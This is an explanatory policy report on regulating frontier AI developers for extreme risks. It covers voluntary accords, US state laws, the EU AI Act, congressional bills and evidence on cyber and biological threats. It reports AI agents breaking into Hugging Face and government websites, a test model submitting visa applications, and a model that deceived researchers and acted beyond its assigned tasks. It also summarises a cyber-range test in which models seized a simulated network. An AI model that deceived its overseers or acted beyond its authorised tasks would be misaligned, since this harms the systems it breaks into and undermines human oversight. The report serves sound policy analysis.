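# Regulating frontier AI developers for extreme risks

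## What frontier AI developers do and who oversees them now

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Such models hold conversations, write software and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer with little human direction. Only a few companies, called frontier developers, have the money and hardware to train them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Regulating these companies for extreme risks means giving a public body some say in how they guard against catastrophic risk. American bills and state laws use that term for the risk of mass casualties or very large financial damage, each with its own threshold.

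Governments began to consider regulating frontier AI seriously in 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a period when OpenAI itself argued for licensing, which forbids an activity until a regulator approves it. The European Union was rewriting its draft AI Act to cover generative models, and governments were meeting for the first AI Safety Summit. Interest in regulation then faded, and international meetings shifted to investment and adoption. In the United States, interest revived in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the change to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. OpenAI and Anthropic later reported that their own AI agents (models that act through software tools as well as conversation) had broken into other companies' systems.

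### From training run to release

A model starts as a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, with random values. In pretraining, the developer runs trillions of fragments of text through the model, and an algorithm changes the parameters slightly after each batch so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is awkward to use. In post-training, the developer turns it into a product by training it on examples of good answers, then having it attempt tasks and reinforcing whatever led to successful attempts.

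Laws usually pick out frontier models by the computation that went into this process, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), the single additions and multiplications a chip performs. For pretraining, a common rule of thumb is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the total computation, N the number of parameters and D the number of text fragments. An invented model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If a data centre ran 100,000 chips, each managing 400 trillion useful operations a second, the job would take about 26 days. That would put the model well over the EU's compute threshold of 10²⁵ and just under California's 10²⁶.

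A developer plans a training run like this months ahead, so a law could require notice of it, or set conditions on it, before it starts. But at that stage the planned amount of computation gives only a rough idea of what the finished model will be able to do, and someone has to test the model to find out more.

Developers run evaluations, structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, during training and again before release. Some measure dangerous skills directly, for example by giving the model a network to break into. Others measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with only the other tools they have, by comparing the results of a group that uses the model with those of a group that doesn't. Developers also test the safeguards meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as refusals, filters and account checks. Most large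 developers have a safety framework, a written account of how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when they find them.

At this stage an outsider could repeat the tests, run different ones or check how the company ran its own. Without such a check, the decision rests with people who also have a product to ship, and they may delay a release or rush it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). A day later, The New York Times reported, based on company emails, that OpenAI executives had called for faster testing and that the proper security checks did not take place, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The Times also reported that staff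 warnings about security went unheeded months before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

Companies also use models internally before releasing them to the public, a practice called internal deployment. Employees use the model to write code and run experiments, sometimes with wide access to company systems. A model can do damage at this stage. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the first case before the White House's new AI task force concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. An official whose authority begins at release cannot act on such an incident. Overseeing internal deployment requires either a duty on companies to report incidents or a right for officials to inspect them.

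Developers release frontier models in two ways. Most keep the model on their own servers and let customers send requests to it through an app or a programming interface. They can then tighten safeguards, close accounts or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters and run a private copy, which nobody can recall. Regulators can therefore still intervene usefully after a hosted model is released, but they need to act before an open-weight model is released.

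### Advising, testing, making rules and enforcing them

A public body that wants to intervene at any of these points can do four things. It can advise, by publishing guidance that developers are free to ignore. It can test models, but unless a law requires access, the developer decides whether to grant it. It can set rules, such as a duty to publish a safety framework or to report an incident within a fixed number of days. And it can enforce rules, by demanding documents, imposing fines or issuing an emergency order that immediately halts or restricts a model.

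The expertise to evaluate models, the right to access them and the authority to sue developers can be held by different bodies, and at present they mostly are. For example, a testing institute may employ excellent researchers but have no right to see a model, while an attorney general may have the right to sue but no staff who can judge the quality of a company's evaluation.

### The White House accord

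In early December 2026, federal oversight in the United States relied on promises. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement usually called the White House accord. Duball gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Microsoft and Amazon also train models but are not among the six companies.

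Each company promised to set up internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to staff those controls with people who have enough authority to keep the models from hacking into systems. Each also promised to bring in an independent external auditor to assess the controls, and to set up a board committee to read the findings. The accord leaves open whether these steps will later become law. Trump called it "morally binding", but the White House did not announce any way to enforce it.

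Some of the promises required little change from the companies. Rugaber and colleagues noted that the companies were already doing part of what the accord describes, or had committed to it before. They also quoted Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California who was sceptical of relying so heavily on self-policing while models grow more capable. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with room for innovation, including innovation in safety.

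The Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, is responsible for carrying out the accord. The administration now says "super intelligence" where others say artificial intelligence. The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which by Stan's account started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The Force commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. One of its vice chairs, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system through which companies give early warning of breaches and other incidents. The Force's leaders told the companies that they would not tolerate late notification. By the White House's account, though, participants in the October meeting did not discuss any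 new laws or rules. Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable agreed with the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets it out:

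| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over model safety; engage an outside auditor; announce a dated plan for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to convene an independent board committee that checks compliance |

It is a little odd that the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would presumably audit against, and those standards are the company's own. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing. A company that misses a deadline does not violate any law, though it does break a public promise to the President, which may have its own consequences.

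### The testing institutes

Two government institutes have the technical staff to examine frontier models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, tests models under agreements with developers and writes voluntary guidelines. The UK AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It does similar work and has a larger research programme. Neither institute can compel a developer to hand over a model, fix problems the testers find or delay a release.

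Earlier in 2026, Trump issued an executive order that set up a US framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. This framework is also voluntary, as Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported. In practice, a developer may find it hard to refuse a government that is also a large customer, and informal federal vetting of releases has developed around these arrangements. This pressure depends on who is in office and what they care about.

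### The state laws

Binding American rules come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. Before the governor signed the bill, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* noted that it would make California the first US state to regulate catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model. It must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also send the office summaries of how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal deployment, so the law covers some of what a developer does before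 release. The law protects employees who report concerns, and the attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

Under this law, California cannot test a model, demand a better safety framework or delay a release. The state holds each developer to the framework that the developer itself has written.

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have required developers to publish a safety plan and hold back unreasonably risky models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #57*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a weaker version that December, after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has also enacted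 a law on frontier developers.

CSIS sees these laws and their foreign counterparts converging on one core duty, which is to adopt and publish a safety framework. California may soon go further. On 7 December, state legislators introduced a package of bills that would impose a moratorium on self-improving AI, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026).

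### The European Union

The EU has the strongest powers now in force over frontier AI developers. Its AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Providers of the largest models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based.

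The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises compliance with the EU AI Act, which the Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or fine the provider. However, the Act does not require developers to get approval before they release a general-purpose model. It also regulates internal deployment less, because most of its duties apply to putting a model on the EU market.

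### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals would give the US government binding powers of its own. None of them is law.

On 23 July 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act. The acronym stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The Act's five original cosponsors included Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, who released a revised version in November. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that increase with a developer's size, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft from about seven weeks earlier, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Bullock judged that draft the best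 federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but harmful on balance as written, because its sweeping preemption would displace state laws.

On 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and a Republican, released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, which then existed only in that form. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the announcement from Jacobs's office, lists mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, civil penalties and a targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models. The Act would let states adopt stronger protections.

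Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, is behind the MONITOR Act. In September, he had called for independent monitors inside AI companies to evaluate and report risks, and for a law requiring every AI company to have such monitors (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*).

Trump opposes federal legislation, according to Duball, and House Speaker Mike Johnson has called agreement on it "elusive". Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had cleared eleven AI bills by mid-September, but none had reached the floor. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 lapses, and its supporters would have to reintroduce it in the next one.

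## Deciding whether a dedicated regulator is needed

The bills in Congress build on an argument in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), which gave three reasons for singling out frontier models. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and testers may miss them. Once a model is widely available, its developer cannot reliably stop people from misusing it. Capabilities also spread fast, which lets people get around safeguards. The 24 authors, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, proposed a process for setting safety standards, requirements to register and report, and some means of making companies comply, possibly including licensing. They conceded that the models of 2023 did not yet seem dangerous enough to pose a severe threat to public safety, and that their definition of a frontier model was too imprecise for a statute.

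Several states and the EU have since adopted reporting duties, but not licensing. Yet *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the Trump administration created a de facto licensing scheme in June 2026, when it restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If so, the US government already controls model releases, but without published rules.

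The case for a dedicated regulator now rests on five claims: developers would not pay for most of the harm they could cause; outsiders cannot see what developers know; competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage; courts act only after harm; and general agencies lack the skill to judge frontier models. All five are at least partly true, but not all of them are reasons to create a new agency.

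### Harm that a developer would not pay for

The purpose of liability law is to put the cost of an accident back on whoever caused it. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a disaster has probability p and causes a loss L, and the company is worth W, then

expected harm = p × L

expected liability = p × (the smaller of L and W)

A hypothetical developer worth $200 billion runs a 1% chance each year of causing a $2 trillion loss. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the developer's expected liability is only $2 billion, because it can't pay more than it is worth. If extra safeguards cost $5 billion a year and halved the risk, they would save society $10 billion a year in expected harm but save the developer only $1 billion. A developer that cared only about its own losses would therefore refuse to pay for them. If victims had only an even chance of proving in court that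 the model was to blame, the developer's saving would fall to $500 million.

The shortfall appears only when the loss exceeds what the company can pay. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, counted damage above $500 million as a "critical harm". The hypothetical developer could pay that sum 400 times over. So this argument is strong for the very worst disasters but rather weak for much of what the bills call catastrophic.

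Accidents also harm developers in ways unrelated to the courts. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, chief executive Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

Courts can also help prevent harm. The prospect of a lawsuit can make a company careful, and a judge can order a defendant to stop. But someone has to bring the case with evidence of a specific danger, and the company usually holds that evidence. Compensation is also a poor remedy for mass deaths.

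### What outsiders can see and judge

Much of what the public knows about unreleased models comes from their developers. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some work because it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in its safety framework. Days earlier, Anthropic had argued in a 186-page report that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounted. Both companies may have been right about their own models, but no American official had the power to require a check.

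This gap in knowledge does not clearly favour regulation. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that lawsuits work better where companies understand the risks better than officials do, because companies can then choose the right precautions themselves, and that safety rules work better where companies could not pay for the harm or might avoid being sued. Frontier AI fits both descriptions. A regulator would therefore need technical staff and access to the companies before detailed rules could do much good.

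Some of that skill already exists at CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, but neither has authority over developers. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the policy researcher Oliver Ritchie compares the British institute to an excellent fire alarm in a building without sprinklers.

Ritchie also doubts that voluntary access will last. Companies now get a useful free service from the institute, but they may have less reason to share their models as the models become more dangerous. If testers warn a company about a new risk and it does nothing, the warning could count against it in a negligence case. Stronger liability could therefore make developers less willing to let outsiders test their models, unless the law requires it.

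### Competition and the record of voluntary promises

Careful testing takes time and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. A rival without such monitoring can use that computing power to train models or serve customers.

By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to back an international means of slowing AI development. They wrote that no company could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Their employers have some interest in this account because it excuses them from acting first, but the companies' conduct gives it some support.

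The clearest example is Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Most such frameworks rest on what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments, in which the company takes a given precaution if a model reaches a given capability. In the first version of its policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next capability level, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

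*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, compares the old and new wording. Anthropic now commits to delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The company also removed a commitment about deleting a model's weights (its parameters). It announced that it was dropping hard unilateral commitments in general, but did not mention that one.

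The rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also added provisions for risk reports and for outside reviewers to examine them. Anthropic (2026) presented the changes as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders saw a broken promise. Anthropic issued three more versions by the end of May. A law like California's, which holds a company to its own framework, can do little to stop the company from weakening that framework.

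OpenAI was also rewriting its framework in August. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists. ARI says that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments in the past two years.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides a broader measure. In 2023 and 2024, companies made eight promises to the Biden White House on matters such as outside testing, security and public reporting. The researchers broke these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and checked 16 companies against them, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024.

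| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average across 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest (OpenAI) | 83% |
| Lowest (Apple) | 13% |
| Average for protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company with a zero may still have good security that it prefers not to describe. The group also included companies that mostly do not develop models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each scored at least 60%. The study is better evidence that outsiders could not tell whether companies had kept their promises than that the companies had broken them.

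On 28 September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relayed reports that in internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing, among other things, that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation.

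OpenAI held the model back even though no statute required it to and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Competitive pressure clearly does not always prevent such restraint. But OpenAI gave up less than it might seem, because it had launched its previous model, GPT-6 Astra, earlier that month. It also made the decision a day before the White House accord, when it had unusual reason to appear careful. And this one case cannot show how often developers release models that an outside examiner would have stopped.

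OpenAI itself does not think promises are enough. Its head of global affairs acknowledged that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and called for mandatory national requirements (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*).

### Liability, disclosure and existing agencies

Congress could respond to these problems without creating a regulator. The main alternatives deal with different parts of them:

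| Alternative | Harm the developer would not pay for | What outsiders can see | Pressure from rivals | Action before harm | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability with compulsory insurance | Covers losses up to the insured sum | Insurers can ask questions | Eases if every developer must insure | Through premiums and policy conditions | Insurers would have to build it |
| Disclosure laws | No change | Whatever the developer must publish | Eases slightly | Early warning, but no power to stop a release | Little needed to publish, much to check |
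| Rules on uses | Some cost moves to users | Little about the developer | No change | Yes, for particular uses | Strong on each sector, weak on models |
| New powers for an existing agency | Agency can require precautions directly | Records and access on demand | Eases for all the developers it covers | Yes | Depends on the agency |

Insurance would make developers pay for some risk in advance, and an insurer could charge a careless company more. But insurers set prices from past claims, and AI has caused no catastrophe that they could use to estimate losses. US law has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance since 1957. Operators now also share a pool that brings the total available after an accident to roughly $16 billion, which is less than 1% of the loss in the example above. Congress has always required reactors to be licensed as well as insured.

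Disclosure laws are cheap and have already had some effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California's law and the EU's code of practice. OpenAI noted that some of its internal practices go beyond legal requirements. A company can abandon those practices most easily under pressure. ARI objects that none of the current laws requires a developer's precautions to be adequate.

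Strengthening an existing agency is the closest alternative to creating a regulator, and for some purposes the two would be the same. For instance, Congress could give CAISI legal powers and keep its staff. Ritchie takes seriously the worry that companies would tell a testing institute less if a regulator could use the information against them. He would keep the two bodies separate and limit what they can share, as Britain does in financial services. The five claims support overseeing the same companies with expertise, access and authority, but they don't establish whether one body should hold all three.

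### Regulating uses, models or companies

Lawmakers also have to decide whether to regulate uses of AI, such as screening job applicants; models, such as those above a compute threshold; or the companies that build the most capable models.

Britain has the longest experience of regulating AI by its uses. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces Britain's preference for leaving AI to sector regulators back to about 2018. The government admitted in 2021 that this could produce inconsistent rules and overlapping duties, but in 2022 it still held that it should regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto but has not yet delivered them.

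Rules on how AI is used work well when the user controls the danger. A hospital can decide whether a person checks an AI diagnosis, but it cannot retrain the model. Ritchie gives the example of a rule that models must resist "jailbreaking", or being tricked into ignoring their safeguards. A government can apply that rule to the few companies able to meet it instead of to thousands of businesses that cannot. Rules on use also don't cover damage that a model causes inside the company that built it, before anyone else has used it.

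A law that regulates models also binds their developers, but it must define which models it covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that computing power is a poor criterion. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. In September 2024, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, OpenAI released a preview of o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at coding, yet it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. Both models owed much of their strength to computation used while answering, which a threshold based on training computation doesn't count. A developer could also try to keep a model just under the threshold.

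Their alternative is to regulate companies, such as those that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year. They estimated that five to ten American companies were developing frontier systems. Such a law could cover how a developer protects research secrets, guards against sabotage by employees and works on unreleased models, as well as the models it sells. Banks and insurers are already regulated as companies, because their products change too quickly to regulate one by one.

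This approach best fits the case for a regulator, since most of what outsiders cannot see happens inside companies. But a small company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model could stay below any spending threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not rule out requirements for particular models, and a law that covers companies could still require them to submit certain models for testing.

### Objections to a regulator

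The best-known sceptics are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations adopt new tools slowly. They also doubt that a developer can make a model safe by itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or for fraud, so they would put most defences elsewhere, such as in email filters and well-maintained software. They warn that restricting powerful models to a few companies concentrates power and leaves everyone exposed when the restriction fails, and they would rather make society resilient.

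The events of 2026 support part of this. Anthropic's Mythos found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the company built resilience by giving selected organisations early access so they could strengthen their defences. But this depended on Anthropic choosing to hold the model back from everyone else, and a less careful developer could have chosen differently. Slow adoption also does not protect against accidents during development, such as when agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Narayanan and Kapoor do want developers to be more open and governments to have more technical expertise, so they object mainly to licensing and limits on release, and much less to inspection.

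Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, tend to argue that fraud, hacking and negligence are already illegal, and that new compliance rules favour companies big enough to afford lawyers. The first argument holds when a person uses AI to commit a crime. It is weaker when an AI agent breaks into a computer that nobody told it to attack, because hacking laws generally depend on someone's intent. A law limited to the largest developers would spare small companies the paperwork, though it would not stop the large developers from trying to shape the rules.

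Another objection is that nobody knows enough to write good standards. Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that the nature of the dangerous properties remains "murky and contested", and that researchers disagree about whether deception in experiments predicts what models will do elsewhere. Unlike the sceptics, they see this as a reason to have a regulator, whose main job, at least at first, should be to gather evidence. This supports giving the regulator early powers to inspect and ask questions, and being more cautious about detailed technical rules.

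A dedicated regulator may be less useful in a country with few frontier developers. If a foreign model helped someone start a pandemic, a British ban on the model would not keep the virus out, and Britain might have denied itself a useful tool for finding a cure. Ritchie accepts part of this argument but thinks it holds mainly where defence is easier than attack, and making a dangerous virus is easier than stopping one. A national regulator could still block models that harm their own users, such as one easily drawn into sexual conversations with children.

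Finally, Congress could delay the decision. Baird (2026) argues in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* that Congress is unprepared to legislate and should first give a bipartisan commission six months to work out what role government should have. Even so, she would immediately require independent reviewers inside the companies and a government safety review, which together would do a good part of a regulator's job.

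## Covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

A law on extreme risks has to name them, because developers can only test for dangers that somebody has described. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for federal legislation, would require every large developer's safety framework to cover five areas: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats; offensive hacking; automated AI research; harmful manipulation, such as foreign influence operations; and autonomy, which includes loss of control. The evidence on these risks is very uneven. Testers can measure a model's hacking skill in a few days for a few thousand dollars, but a good trial of how much models help people in a laboratory takes months, and there is no agreed test for loss of control.

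### Cyberattacks

An attacker usually has to find a weakness in a computer system, work out how to exploit it, break in, and then move through the network to reach something worth stealing or damaging. AI models can help a person at each step, and the newest can carry out the whole sequence alone. Many copies of a model can also run at once at low cost, so one person could attack far more targets than before. If those targets included hospitals or power grids, the result could be catastrophic.

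The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published the strongest evidence so far on 1 December 2026. Its staff had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network for an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI had planted a weak route for the model to find in its earlier simulations, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build the network, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the network had separate corporate, management and research zones, protected internal traffic, and software on each machine to block malicious activity. Each model started with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research zone.

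AISI tested three OpenAI models. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve runs is a small sample, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the data, still runs from about 74% to 100%. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier AISI simulation, of a small and weakly defended company, in April. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that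 the institute had expected Zero Energy "to hold for a lot longer".

Several conditions made the task easier than attacking a well-run company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Nobody watched the network or responded to alarms. The machines lacked the latest security updates, and AISI turned off a built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation. A mistake in setting up the network gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

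The lack of defenders is probably the most important difference between the simulation and a real network. The median run lasted 15 hours, which would have given a security team some time to notice the intruder. But other differences make real networks easier to attack. Zero Energy had no real users to trick and none of the forgotten old systems that most companies have. AISI also noted that a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. The simulation also left out cloud services, which most organisations rely on. So the models can break into a small, carefully built network that nobody is guarding, but the test didn't measure their chances against a bank with security analysts working overnight.

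Tests on real products have had more mixed results. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular describes setting the model challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra's success rate on the hard challenges was 39%, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top tier, "Elite".

A model's skill can also be hard to separate from the effort people put into using it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The research group combined about fifteen sets of test problems into one index, which mostly measures how well models exploit known flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Some sceptics who had argued that it was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were looking at results from an early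 version of Mythos, and others at tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding new flaws was weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws found was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic's programme for these organisations included up to $100 million in free use of its models, so they may have searched harder. A regulator that only counted new flaws could not have separated the model's ability from the effect of Anthropic's spending. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

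For cyberattacks, a regulator could measure how often a model completes an attack on a fixed budget, how long it takes and what it costs. It could run the test with safeguards on and off, and again with defenders on the network. It would also want to measure how much the model helps a human attacker, which AISI did not do. It would have to keep replacing the tests, since one of them, Zero Energy, took five months to build and was beaten the first time AISI used it.

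Records of real attacks provide a check on the simulations. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November software makers were fixing unusually many flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited them. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) adds that the attackers exploited no new kinds of weakness, that their tools were easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of what the agency saw. The NCSC attributed much of the rise to freely available hacking software combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access. A regulator that covered only the most capable models would therefore do little about many of the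 present attacks, and its job would be to prevent worse ones.

### Biological weapons

The main worry about biology is that a model could give untrained people some of the skills they have so far lacked to make a dangerous virus. It could explain techniques, help them plan and suggest why an experiment had failed. Trained people could benefit too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that scientists from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

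Models began to beat specialists on written tests in early 2025. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. That summer, the research organisation Active Site ran a trial to test whether such models would help beginners do laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly divided 153 people with little or no laboratory experience into two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological help. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus.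 The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

The main measure was how many people finished the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with anything from a cut of about three-quarters in the success rate to more than a doubling.

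Other results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further through the procedures at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks and estimated that models would multiply success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. This is suggestive, but they decided to do the calculation only after seeing the results.

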